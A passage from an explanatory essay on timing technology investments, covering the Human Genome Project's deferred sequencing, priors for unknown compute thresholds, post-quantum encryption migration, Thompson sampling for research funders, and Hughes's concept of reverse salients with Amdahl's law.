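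Waiting also creates a staffing problem. A planner can put money in the bank, but a team with nothing to do for three years will leave unless the planner keeps paying it. If training new specialists takes as long as the hardware takes to improve, the planner needs to start training them before the hardware is ready.

A planner can often avoid choosing a single date by buying in stages. In the deadline model, each dollar buys the most computing if the planner spends it $1/g$ before the deadline. The planner should save any money that arrives earlier until that date, and spend any that arrives later on hardware immediately. This assumes the planner is allowed to save. If a laboratory's grant expires at the end of the year and the best date is three years later, it may as well buy a small machine and start learning.

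### The Human Genome Project's deferred sequencing

The Human Genome Project is a large real case of this kind of planning. It aimed to read all 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of human DNA. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy (DOE) led the American part and expected to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in total. Their first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (NIH and DOE, 1990), put the cost of sequencing at $2 to $5 a base, even in laboratories that did it routinely. At that price, the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. One person with one of the best machines could sequence about 2,000 bases a day, so would have needed about 4,100 years to finish the genome.

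NIH and DOE therefore would not consider sequencing anything as large as a whole chromosome until the cost fell below 50 cents a base. At that price, the genome would cost $1.5 billion, or half the total budget. They aimed to reach 50 cents within five years and planned to review the cost then. Because existing methods might not reach that price, the agencies also funded entirely new ones.

Only the large-scale sequencing had to wait. In the first five years the agencies planned to:

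- map the human chromosomes, which meant finding landmarks along the DNA so that researchers could later put the sequenced pieces in order;
- sequence 10 million bases of human DNA in pilot projects, in stretches of 200,000 to a million bases, mainly to test and improve the methods;
- sequence another 20 million bases from simpler organisms;
- build databases and software for the results;
- increase the number of trainees to about 600 a year.

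The waiting formula gives a rough check on this schedule. If the agencies had spent the full $200 million a year on sequencing at 1990 prices, the job would have taken 30 years at $2 a base or 75 years at $5. Their target implied that the cost would fall four- to tenfold in five years. With these figures, the formula gives a best wait of about 7.6 years in either case, or a start in 1998. The project began its main sequencing effort in 1998 and 1999. The close match is partly luck, because the actual budget was smaller and the cost fell more slowly than planned, but it suggests that postponing the sequencing by several years was reasonable.

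In 1993, Collins and Galas reported in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* that sequencing might reach the planned 50 cents a base by 1996, but that laboratories would still be far too slow to sequence the whole genome. They set a target of 50 million bases a year by 1998, a rate at which the genome would have taken 60 years. The agencies had made a price their condition for going ahead, but a lower price did not guarantee the capacity they also needed. Collins and Galas estimated that finishing by 2005 would require spending $100 million a year on sequencing technology alone, starting immediately.

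That money was hard to find. The two agencies' budget had never reached the planned $200 million a year, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Revised 5-Year Research Goals of the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1993) put it at about $170 million for the 1994 fiscal year.

The agencies also missed their training target. Collins and Galas called 600 trainees a year unattainable because too few places could train people across biology, computing and engineering. The agencies had started on this early, but still too late to get the numbers they wanted.

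By October 1998, eight years into the Human Genome Project, laboratories could sequence about 90 million bases a year for roughly 50 cents per base. Researchers worldwide had finished sequencing about 6% of the human genome. The US agencies had already spent almost $1.9 billion, according to the yearly budgets in *Managing "Big Science"* (Lambright, 2002). Much of that money went on maps, other organisms and better technology, so postponing the sequencing did not postpone most of the spending.

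In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that his new company, Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for $300 million. Celera had access to a new generation of sequencing machines from its partner, Applied Biosystems. According to Lambright, Francis Collins, who led the public project, responded by turning it into a crash program. The public consortium later moved its deadline for a working draft from December 2001 to spring 2000. The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* links the earlier date to a successful three-year pilot phase as well as private competition.

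The public project then went from 10% to 90% of the genome in only 15 months, while Celera generated its data in nine, according to *The Human Genome Sequence Expedition*. The two announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. By November 2002, the public project could sequence more than 1.4 billion bases a year for less than 9 cents each, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. At that price, 3 billion bases would cost about $270 million, a small fraction of the cost in 1990. The project finished in 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule and before sequencing costs began to fall much faster in 2008.

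Celera resembles the faster ship in Kennedy's example because it started eight years after the public project and produced a draft at the same time. But *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), Celera's own paper, explains that the company's assembly of the genome also used the public project's data. A late starter can benefit from work that others chose to begin earlier.

The public project also paid for some of the progress it was waiting for. Gottbrath's planner can wait a year because the chip industry will improve computers anyway. In 1990 sequencing had a much smaller market, so NIH and DOE could not count on other buyers to bring the price down. If they had saved their money until sequencing cost 50 cents a base, they would probably have waited longer, and would have had no maps or trained laboratories when the price fell.

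## How can one plan without knowing when the threshold will be crossed?

The error bars in the transistor example cover only uncertainty about the hardware, not about how much computing the application needs. For a new kind of application, researchers often don't know that amount, and may not know it even to within a factor of a thousand. A planner can still estimate the date usefully, because a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date only by the time the trend takes to improve tenfold.

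### Spreading the requirement over several orders of magnitude

Suppose hardware performance grows tenfold every five years, and an application needs between 100 and 1,000,000 times present performance. Hardware will reach the bottom of that range in year 10 and the top in year 30, so a 10,000-fold uncertainty about the requirement leaves only 20 years of uncertainty about the date. If the planner considers each of the four orders of magnitude in the range equally likely to contain the requirement, each has a 25% chance and takes five years to pass. The threshold therefore has a 5% chance of being crossed in any given year of the window.

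A faster trend narrows the window. Computing in the largest AI training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate the same four orders of magnitude pass in 5.7 years. But most of that growth comes from spending, which can't rise so fast for long. The last row of this table shows what happens if fivefold growth stops after four years and computing then grows only as fast as the performance per dollar of AI chips:

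| Growth in available computing | Window opens | Window closes | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every five years | year 10 | year 30 | 5 points |
| Fivefold a year | year 2.9 | year 8.6 | 17.5 points |
| Fivefold a year for four years, then 49% a year | year 2.9 | year 22.5 | 17.5 points, then 4.3 |

In the last case, the chance of crossing the threshold before the slowdown is only one in five. If a spending boom ends before the threshold is crossed, the planner should expect a much longer wait than they would have predicted from the boom.

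### Is an even spread justified?

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the main argument for spreading the probability evenly. He considers one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows the effort required even to an order of magnitude. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range should contain more than 30% of the probability. The example above passes, with 25% in each tenfold range.

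For such problems he suggests a log-uniform distribution, which is flat on a logarithmic scale between the lowest plausible difficulty, $x$, and the highest, $y$. The chance of success before spending $z$ is then

$$P = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

Every doubling of resources adds the same chance of success. For hardware, let $z$ be the available performance. The chance of success is one half when $z$ reaches 10,000 times the present level, which happens in year 20 of the first example. This assumes that the problem needs only computing, and that someone is using the new hardware to try to solve it.

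One objection is that the planner chose the limits of 100 and 1,000,000, and the calculation only turns them into dates. The result does depend mostly on the prior, meaning the probabilities the planner starts with. For someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem, Cotton-Barratt recommends a different prior, the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. After $z$ resources have failed to solve the problem, the chance that one more unit will solve it is $\alpha/z$ under the Pareto distribution, where $\alpha$ is a constant that the planner must also estimate, and $1/(z \ln(y/z))$ under the log-uniform distribution, where $y$ is the upper limit.

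Each year of hardware growth adds performance in proportion to the current level $z$, which cancels the $1/z$ in the chance of success per unit of added performance. The chance of success in the coming year therefore stays constant under the Pareto distribution, but rises under the log-uniform distribution as performance approaches the upper limit.

Suppose both models give a 5% chance of success in year 11, and by year 25 nothing has worked. Under the log-uniform model, the chance of success in the next year is now 20%, and success is certain by year 30. Under the Pareto model, the chance is still 5%, and the average further wait is about 20 years. The fifteen years of failure favor the Pareto model by less than two to one, which is weak evidence for choosing between them. A planner should therefore be very reluctant to rely on the 30-year limit without separate evidence for it.

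Sometimes there is evidence of where the threshold lies. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a problem that a slow, repetitive method would certainly solve at a cost of 100,000 units. In hardware terms, if a brute-force method is known to work at 100,000 times present performance, the problem should be solved by year 25 even if nobody finds a better method. The probability is then concentrated at that date instead of spread evenly. He also warns that some problems have no solution, so the probabilities may add up to less than one.

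The prior affects the yearly chance less than it affects the closing date. Doubling the width of the range on the logarithmic scale only halves the yearly chance. To cut it from 5% to 0.5%, the planner would have to spread the requirement over 40 orders of magnitude, which is hard to defend for a solvable problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses similar reasoning to argue that solvable problems differ less in tractability than people tend to assume.

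### Methods that improve with computing

Some planning rules work whenever the threshold is crossed, such as preferring methods that improve as computing gets cheaper. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing have beaten the alternatives by a large margin. For example, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game.

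Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks researchers go wrong by treating the available computing as constant, which would make building in human knowledge one of the only ways to improve a program. In fact, it keeps growing. Suppose a hand-built method starts with an advantage equivalent to having ten times as much computing, but gains nothing from faster machines. If the computing that a fixed budget buys grows 49% a year, a method that scales with computing catches up in 5.8 years. If computing grows fivefold a year, it catches up in 1.4 years.

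These figures suggest that Sutton somewhat overstates how quickly computation grows. He writes that "massively more computation" becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. After a three-year project, a fixed budget buys only 3.3 times as much computation, compared with 125 times as much if computing grows fivefold a year. His advice suits a ten-year program, or a laboratory with a rapidly growing budget, better than a doctoral student who needs results in three years.

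The rule also works only where computing limits progress. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) reposted Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* and asked which problems it applies to. For instance, a robot held back by its motors will not improve much even if its control software can use more processors.

### Prototypes and repeated attempts

A prototype can partly reveal an unknown requirement. Donald Michie thought Babbage should have aimed for a working model. Gwern Branwen's *Timing Technology* generalizes this argument and treats building a prototype as buying an option. The prototype shows that the idea works and identifies what is missing, so others can work on the missing part and scale up the design as soon as they have it.

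An attempt may also reveal that the requirement is lower than theory suggests. Theoretical analysis had apparently ruled out sending radio signals across the Atlantic before Guglielmo Marconi did it. Neither he nor the theorists knew about the layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects radio waves back to Earth.

If a prototype fails because the hardware isn't good enough yet, the planner should try again later. The neuroscientist Edward Boyden calls this "failure rebooting" and credits it for optogenetics, which controls nerve cells with light, and expansion microscopy, which physically enlarges a specimen so that an ordinary microscope can show finer detail.

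How often should a planner retry? With an even spread of requirements, each tenfold gain in hardware is equally likely to make the difference, so the attempts should come at regular intervals. Frequent attempts waste money, while rare ones leave a workable idea unused. Suppose an attempt costs $C$, each year of delay after the crossing date costs $L$, and the window is $W$ years long. Attempts at intervals of $\tau$ years cost about $CW/2\tau$ on average before one succeeds, and the average delay of $\tau/2$ costs $L\tau/2$. The total is smallest when

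$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{CW}{L}}$$

If the window is 20 years, each attempt costs $1 million and each year of delay costs $5 million, the planner should try every two years. If attempts cost four times as much, the interval only doubles, to four years.

Repeated failure should make the planner doubt that the idea will ever work, but it may not be a reason to stop. Say the planner gives the idea a 50% chance of being impossible and spreads the other 50% evenly over four orders of magnitude, with an attempt after each tenfold gain. The first attempt has a 12.5% chance of success. After three failures, the chance that the idea ever works has fallen from 50% to 20%, but the chance that the next attempt succeeds has risen from 12.5% to 20%. This rise depends on the range having an upper limit. Without one, each failure would make success on the next attempt less likely, and the planner should gradually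 try less often.

### Starting with whatever takes longest

If a task takes ten years, it must start ten years before anyone needs the result. When the date is uncertain, the slowest tasks should therefore start first. Replacing encryption that quantum computers could break is a current example.

Public-key encryption allows two computers to communicate secretly without having shared a key in advance. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. To break RSA, one of the most widely used schemes, an attacker would have to factor a number that is typically 2,048 binary digits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered an algorithm that would let a quantum computer do this efficiently, but nobody has yet built a large enough machine.

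Attackers can prepare for that machine today by storing encrypted messages and waiting. This is known as "harvest now, decrypt later," as Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains. Michele Mosca, a Canadian researcher in quantum computing, expressed the resulting planning problem as an inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years that data must stay secret, $y$ the years it will take to replace the encryption, and $z$ the years until a quantum computer can break it. An organization is in trouble if

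$$x + y > z$$

If an organization needs $y$ years to replace its encryption, it will send its last message under the old encryption $y$ years from now, and that message must stay secret for another $x$ years. A hospital that needs ten years to replace its encryption and must protect records for twenty is safe only if a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is at least 30 years away.

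There is good evidence that $y$ is large. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years. The move from the SHA-1 hashing algorithm to its successor began in 2005 and was supposed to take five years. Although it was fairly simple, it took about twelve, according to SC Media's *You need to prepare for post-quantum cryptography now. Here's why*.

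Estimates of $z$ vary much more. Google and some others think the machine could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s, according to National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*. For most organizations the decision is the same across nearly this whole range, so shortening $y$ would help them more than estimating $z$ better. If a ten-year replacement started at the end of 2026 and the machine arrived in 2039, the last messages sent under the old encryption would stay secret for only about three years.

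The inequality also helps set priorities. Data that must stay secret for decades should be protected first. Digital signatures, which prove who issued a message or a software update, can often wait a little longer, because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. US deadlines follow this order, requiring the most sensitive federal systems to adopt new key-exchange methods by the end of 2030 and new signatures by the end of 2031.

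Signature checks built into hardware are an exception, because they can be difficult or impossible to update after a device ships. The US National Security Agency therefore advised buyers in December 2026 to insist on quantum-resistant protection in new devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. For such a device, $y$ includes the time until its owner replaces it.

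Progress elsewhere has been quick. The internet company Cloudflare says 73% of human traffic on its network already uses the new encryption. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (2026) also reports a Boston Consulting Group estimate that the whole transition could cost 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. Because the cost is this low, starting too early is a much smaller mistake than starting too late.

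Starting early risks choosing a poor replacement. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic said an algorithm it had developed lowered its long-term confidence in two of the main new standards. NIST replied three days later that it remained confident in them, according to Fakti's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*. The sensible response is to build systems that can change algorithms again, which the NSA also recommends. NIST allows organizations to combine old and new encryption, so that an attacker must break both.

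A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) on problems with unknown deadlines gives another reason to start early. One more person's effort adds little if the deadline is late, because many others will have time to work on the problem, but it adds more if the deadline is early. A planner should therefore give early deadlines more weight than their probability and importance alone would justify. This reasoning doesn't apply to tasks that can't be finished by an early deadline however soon they start.

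### The falling requirement for breaking RSA

The quantum case also shows that the requirement can change faster than the hardware. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*, estimated that breaking RSA with a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered the estimate to under one million using the same hardware assumptions.

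Physical qubits are error-prone, so a machine must combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. Gidney reduced the number of logical qubits needed from about 6,200 to about 1,400, largely by adapting a recent method that does the arithmetic approximately and in small pieces. He also stored each idle logical qubit in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352.

The smaller machine would have to run for about five days instead of eight hours. Multiplying qubits by time gives 6.7 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and about 4.5 million for the 2025 design, so the total work fell by only a third while the size of the machine fell twentyfold. Size matters more for the crossing date, because an attacker who can build a machine at all can probably run it for a week.

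If quantum hardware improved tenfold every five years, cutting the requirement twentyfold would bring the crossing date forward by six and a half years. Together with the six years that passed between 2019 and 2025, this would have shortened the expected wait by twelve and a half years. A planner who tracked only the number of qubits in existing machines would have missed more than half of that change.

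Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. Estimates in 2026 did fall by that much, but they did change the assumptions:

- *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates that fewer than 100,000 qubits could break RSA in a month, using denser error correction. Each qubit would need connections to ten others, some of them far away.
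- *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) puts RSA at 67,000 to 102,000 qubits, made from individual atoms that the machine can move around. The figure of 10,000 in the title is not for RSA.
- Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, need only 22,593 qubits and about three days. Their "cat qubits" would suffer one of the two main kinds of error only about once a century, far less often than anyone has demonstrated. If it happened about once an hour, they would need roughly 45,000. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, a company that is developing cat qubits.

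A quantum computer that needs fewer qubits won't necessarily be built sooner. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine with half a million simply connected qubits may be easier to build than a smaller one whose connections are harder to make. They also estimate that fewer than half a million qubits could break the elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier work suggested. A planner who tracks only the threshold for breaking RSA might therefore miss that elliptic-curve keys could be broken first.

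Existing hardware is also worse than most of these estimates assume. They usually assume one error per thousand operations. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (Nasir and Ahmad, 2026) reports a median of about four per thousand on large superconducting machines. With measured error rates, the median requirement for RSA is about 4.6 times the conventional estimate, and the top of the 90% interval is forty times the bottom. On a trend of tenfold growth every five years, hardware would take eight years to cross that interval.

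The methods are still improving. In November 2026, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* used AI to search for better circuits and reduced the number of the most resource-intensive operations to less than a sixth of Gidney's figure. Gidney supports retiring the vulnerable encryption by 2035 even though he doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030. He writes, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

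### Why a rough date helps funders more than founders

*Timing Technology* observes that researchers at MIT's Media Lab in the 1980s correctly predicted much of ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s, but few of them got rich from it. Apple and Google succeeded with smartphones only after a long series of disappointing predecessors.

A founder gets too few attempts for a rough forecast to help much. Branwen adds that waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because the first company to launch once the idea becomes feasible may take most of the market. Founders therefore keep trying too early, in case the technology has just become good enough.

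If the crossing date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 20-year window, as in the first example, a founder with enough money for three years has at most a 15% chance that the crossing comes in that time. A funder can cover the whole window by backing seven such teams in succession. If computing grows fivefold a year, the founder's maximum chance rises to 52%, so a rough forecast is much more useful to a founder when the trend is fast.

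Asking researchers whether the time is right may not help, since few will recommend that their own field shut down for twenty years. Investors also struggle to profit from a general forecast. An investor could have been right about the rise of cars and still lost money, since there were 272 American car companies in 1909, and after decades of failures and mergers only three major ones remained, two of which later went bankrupt.

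A research funder can work with a less precise date. Branwen's example is DARPA, the US defense research agency, which gives each project manager several years and considerable freedom. It can use a trend to decide which projects to prepare and which old failures to revisit. But if all of a funder's projects rely on the same hardware trend and that trend stops, they will all be late, and having more of them won't reduce that risk.

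### Thompson sampling

Branwen compares society's repeated attempts at a technology to Thompson sampling, an algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Playing the machine with the best record earns money now, but the gambler may never discover that another one is better.

In Thompson sampling, the gambler keeps a probability distribution for each machine's chance of paying out. On each turn, the gambler draws one random value from each distribution, plays the machine with the highest value, and updates that machine's distribution with the result. The gambler therefore plays each machine with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

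Suppose one machine has paid out in 6 of 10 plays and another in 1 of 4. If the gambler initially considered all odds equally likely, there is a 14% chance that the second machine is better, so the gambler plays it 14% of the time. If the second machine then fails to pay out six more times, the chance falls to about 1%. It never reaches zero, so the gambler always has some chance of discovering that the early results were bad luck.

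Branwen argues that entrepreneurs collectively do something similar. A new idea attracts many startups. Most fail and interest collapses, but every few years an optimist tries again, and occasionally one succeeds. Each attempt may look foolish for the person making it, yet society benefits from someone checking. The best model is a "restless" bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines whose odds change over time. The gambler must keep testing every machine at some minimum rate, because one that was useless five years ago may now be the best.

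Branwen therefore advises funders to keep their investments diverse, avoid putting too much into an early success, and return to old failures when forecasts suggest that the hardware may be ready. He also suggests awarding some grants by lottery, to give unpopular ideas a chance, and backing proposals that divide reviewers. An analysis he quotes found that managers at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even if another rated them poorly. This doesn't show that choosing proposals this way produces better research.

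The analogy gives weaker support to the claim that the existing system works well. A single gambler remembers every result and collects every payout, whereas founders often don't know why earlier companies failed. They also keep only a small part of what a successful technology is worth to society, but bear much of the loss when they fail. Branwen accepts this conflict between private and social incentives, and concludes that rapid progress depends on people willing to take bad personal bets. But nothing ensures that the number of such people matches the number of attempts Thompson sampling would produce. Fashion could easily lead to far too many attempts in one decade and too few in the next.

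Thompson sampling also works best when plays are cheap and results come quickly. An attempt at a new technology may take five years and cost millions, so there may be only four or five attempts before the opportunity passes. Playing a slot machine doesn't improve its odds, whereas a failed project can help later ones by leaving behind trained people, better components and a market for parts.

Engineers can usually find out why a product failed, whereas a gambler learns only whether the machine paid out. If the batteries were too expensive, engineers can follow the price of batteries and try again when it has fallen far enough, which is better than trying again at random.

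## What is a reverse salient, and how is one identified?

A reverse salient is a part of a large, growing system that holds back the rest. The American historian Thomas Hughes made the idea well known in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electrification, where he wrote that as a system evolves toward a goal, "some components fall behind or out of line," and the whole system's growth suffers. *The Weakest Link*, a column for managers in strategy+business by the technology writer Nicholas Carr, quotes the passage. If a product failed because its batteries cost too much, its engineers know which price to watch, but it can be much harder to tell which part is holding back a large system that is still growing.

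Hughes borrowed the term "reverse salient" from military history. A salient is a bulge in a front line, and a reverse salient is a section of an advancing line that has fallen back. The term is rare even in military writing. Shields reports in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* (2007) that an online search for it returned hundreds of results, all of which led to Hughes.

A component can become a reverse salient without changing, because the parts around it have improved. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gives the example of the ship's compass. A magnetic compass worked well on a wooden sailing ship. In the nineteenth century shipbuilders switched to iron hulls and later added electric motors, and both disturbed the compass. The errors also became more serious as naval guns gained range, since an error of one degree moves the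 point of aim by about 17 meters for every kilometer of range. By the First World War several inventors, including Elmer Sperry, had introduced the gyrocompass, which finds north from the Earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetic fields.

### From reverse salient to critical problem

Before engineers can work on a complaint such as "ships' compasses are unreliable," they have to turn it into one or more definite problems, which Hughes called critical problems. Sperry's was how to build a compass that didn't depend on magnetism. Someone else might have tried to shield the magnetic compass or correct its readings. The choice matters because some versions of the problem have no good solution.

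According to Shields, Hughes wrote about critical problems in a 1971 biography of Sperry and first used the military metaphor "reverse salient" in a 1976 article on high-voltage power lines. These lines leaked power between the wires as engineers raised the voltage. Three engineers working independently, at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell, eventually eliminated the leak.

Hughes never gave a strict test for a reverse salient, so Shields extracted four conditions from his examples:

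- the system is actively expanding;
- people who could fix the problem are able to see it;
- the system can't reach an important goal without fixing it;
- the problem is specific to that system, unlike a general shortage of capital.

The last condition keeps the concept distinct from economic history in general. A planner should be less strict about it, because a shortage that affects everyone can still stop a project.

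In a 1987 essay, Hughes distinguished two kinds of solution to a reverse salient. Conservative inventions improve and preserve the existing system. If none is good enough, the solution may be a radical invention that gives rise to a competing system, as the history of direct current shows.

### Direct current and the cost of copper

Thomas Edison's first power stations supplied direct current, which flows steadily in one direction, at about 110 volts. Some of the power was lost as heat in the wires. If customers draw power $P$ at voltage $V$ through wires of resistance $R$, then

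$$\frac{\text{power lost}}{\text{power delivered}} = \frac{PR}{V^2}$$

Doubling the distance doubles the resistance of the wires. To keep the loss at the same percentage, the company must also double their cross-sectional area, so the wires need four times as much copper. Doubling the voltage cuts the copper needed to a quarter. At 110 volts, the cost of copper made it uneconomic to supply customers more than about a mile from the station.

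Edison tried to solve this within his own system by using a three-wire circuit, different arrangements of generators, and storage batteries (Dedehayir, 2009, *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept*). The three-wire circuit put 220 volts across the outer wires, while each lamp, connected between an outer wire and the middle one, still received 110 volts. If all three wires were equally thick, this saved five-eighths of the copper. But because the copper needed rises with the square of the distance, the same amount of copper would reach only about 1.6 times as far.

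A much longer range required a high voltage on the line and a low one at the lamp. A transformer, which is two coils of wire around an iron core, can convert one to the other if the current is alternating, meaning that it reverses direction many times a second. The changing current in one coil produces a current in the other, at a voltage set by the number of turns in each. Edison could not use transformers because his system ran on steady current, which produces nothing in the second coil. At 1,100 volts, ten times Edison's voltage, the same amount of copper carries the same power ten times as far, because the wires can have a tenth of the cross-section.

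In Hughes's terms this was a radical solution. The direct-current system's worst problem disappeared, but so, eventually, did most of the direct-current system.

strategy+business credits Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor with breaking through the limit on distance, which mixes up two problems. Engineers were already using transformers to extend the range by 1886. Alternating current then had a reverse salient of its own, the lack of a practical motor, and Tesla's patents of 1888 addressed that. George Westinghouse, Edison's rival, bought them.

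Edison's experiments show that he knew distribution cost too much, although the column also says he was too attached to direct current to realize that it was the reverse salient. His mistake was to choose saving copper without raising the voltage very far as the critical problem. A planner could have come to doubt that choice by comparing the 1.6-fold gain in range with the much larger gain that a regional network needed.

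Even "direct current" is a slightly inaccurate diagnosis. The problem in the 1880s was that there was no cheap way to change its voltage. Modern electronics can do this efficiently, so engineers now use direct current for some of the world's longest power lines. It is safer to name the function a system lacks than to blame the existing technology.

### Bottlenecks and imbalances

Dedehayir distinguishes a reverse salient from a bottleneck, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A bottleneck limits a system's current output. It becomes a reverse salient only if someone needs more output than it allows.

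In 1969 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described a similar idea, which he called technological imbalances. In one of his examples, workers made bicycle hubs by forming them and then drilling them. When manufacturers found a faster way to form hubs, output did not rise until they could also drill faster. Suppose the drills can finish 500 hubs a day and the factory sells 500. Drilling is the bottleneck, but the owner has no reason to improve it. If orders rise to 800 a day, drilling also becomes a reverse salient because it keeps the factory from filling them.

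Rosenberg wanted to explain why inventors work on some problems and not others, and inventors can see from an imbalance of this kind where an improvement would be useful. Hughes's reverse salients can be organizations, laws or shortages of skilled people as well as machinery.

### Measuring the gap between two components

One way to look for a reverse salient is to compare what one component supplies with what another uses. *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap* (Dedehayir and Mäkinen, 2008) does this for personal computers and the games that ran on them between 1996 and 2006.

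They compared 161 clock speeds of Intel and AMD processors with 1,207 data points on the minimum processor speeds required by games. They also compared the maximum memory of 88 Nvidia and ATI graphics cards with 1,083 data points on the minimum graphics memory required by games. They drew a curve through each set of data and measured the vertical distance between the two curves in each comparison at each date, which they called the performance gap.

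Games lagged behind the hardware throughout. The gap in processor speed grew until 2003, reaching as much as 2,300 megahertz, and then shrank, while the gap in graphics memory kept growing. Dedehayir and Mäkinen concluded that games were the reverse salient in the computer's gaming performance.

Their measure, the absolute gap between two components, can mislead when both improve exponentially. If games always need a quarter of the memory on the best card, the gap is 6 megabytes when the best card has 8, and 384 megabytes when it has 512. The gap grows 64-fold, although games stay two doublings behind. A ratio or a lag in years avoids this problem. In the processor data, clock speeds began to rise steeply around 2000 and game requirements around 2003, which suggests a lag of roughly three years.

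Dedehayir and Mäkinen interpret the shrinking processor gap as a sign that games were making better use of the available speed. The gap probably shrank partly because clock speeds stalled after 2004, so games would have caught up even if their own rate of growth hadn't changed.

The diagnosis is also doubtful, because a game's minimum requirement is a business decision. A developer can raise it at any time, but doing so loses customers with older computers. Dedehayir and Mäkinen think developers probably held back demanding games until enough people owned the hardware. If so, the reverse salient was the stock of old computers in people's homes, and better game programming would not have removed it. They also warn that progress in processors and graphics cards may have had causes outside gaming.

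### Calculating which improvement would help most

A gap shows that a component is behind, but not how much the system would gain if it caught up. For a computation, Amdahl's law gives the answer. It is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who made the underlying argument in 1967. If a fraction $p$ of the running time becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

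$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose the code that takes 90% of a program's running time becomes 100 times faster. The new running time is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the old one, so the program runs 9.2 times faster. The unimproved code, which used to take 10% of the running time, now takes 92%. Making the fast part ten times faster again would speed up the program by only 8%, whereas doubling the speed of the slow part would speed it up by 85%.

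A planner can combine Amdahl's law with a hardware trend to predict when the slow part will start to matter. In this table, hardware doubles the speed of 90% of the original work every two years and does nothing for the rest:

| Year | Speed of the improving part | Speed of the whole program | Share of time taken by the part that doesn't improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 31% |
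| 8 | 16 | 6.4 | 64% |
| 12 | 64 | 8.8 | 88% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 99% |

The part that doesn't improve takes up half the running time after a little over six years. If fixing it takes five years, work should begin almost immediately, while that part still takes up only a tenth of the running time and looks unimportant.

Planners should choose which component to improve by comparing the time saved per dollar, and the component that takes the most time doesn't always come out ahead. Suppose one part takes 60% of the running time and another takes 30%. For the same money, engineers could make the larger part 5% faster or the smaller part twice as fast. The first change saves about 3% of the total running time, and the second saves 15%.

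Amdahl's law assumes that the parts run one after another, so their times add up. In a factory where some workers form hubs while others drill them, the slowest step limits output, and speeding up any other step doesn't increase it. Many computers fall between these cases, because a processor can do some of its calculations while it waits for data.

### Comparing growth rates

A component with plenty of spare capacity today can still become the reverse salient if it improves more slowly than the rest. If a system needs each of its inputs in fixed proportion to its output, the slowest-growing input will eventually limit it. The date follows from a version of the crossing-date formula:

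$$\text{years until it binds} = \frac{\ln(\text{supply}/\text{need})}{\text{growth rate of need} - \text{growth rate of supply}}$$

Suppose the supply of some input is ten times what the system needs. The need grows 49% a year, in step with the price-performance of AI chips, while the supply grows 10% a year. The continuous growth rates are 0.40 and 0.095, so the input becomes the limit in 7.6 years. If its supply grew 20% a year, this would take 10.6 years.

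This calculation can identify a reverse salient before it slows anything down, so it is the most useful of the three methods for long-range planning. The chip industry applied the same reasoning to its own components in its roadmaps. In AI computing, this reasoning points to memory and electrical power.

It also relies most heavily on extrapolation. The date depends on the difference between two uncertain growth rates, so when the rates are close, a small error in either one can move the date by many years.

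Without good performance data, strategy+business suggests less formal signs, such as parts with disproportionately high costs, clusters of patents and research papers, and new customer complaints. For example, server buyers used to care mainly about processing power. Then a handful of companies began to complain about their electricity bills, and within a couple of years power management had become a major problem for the whole industry.

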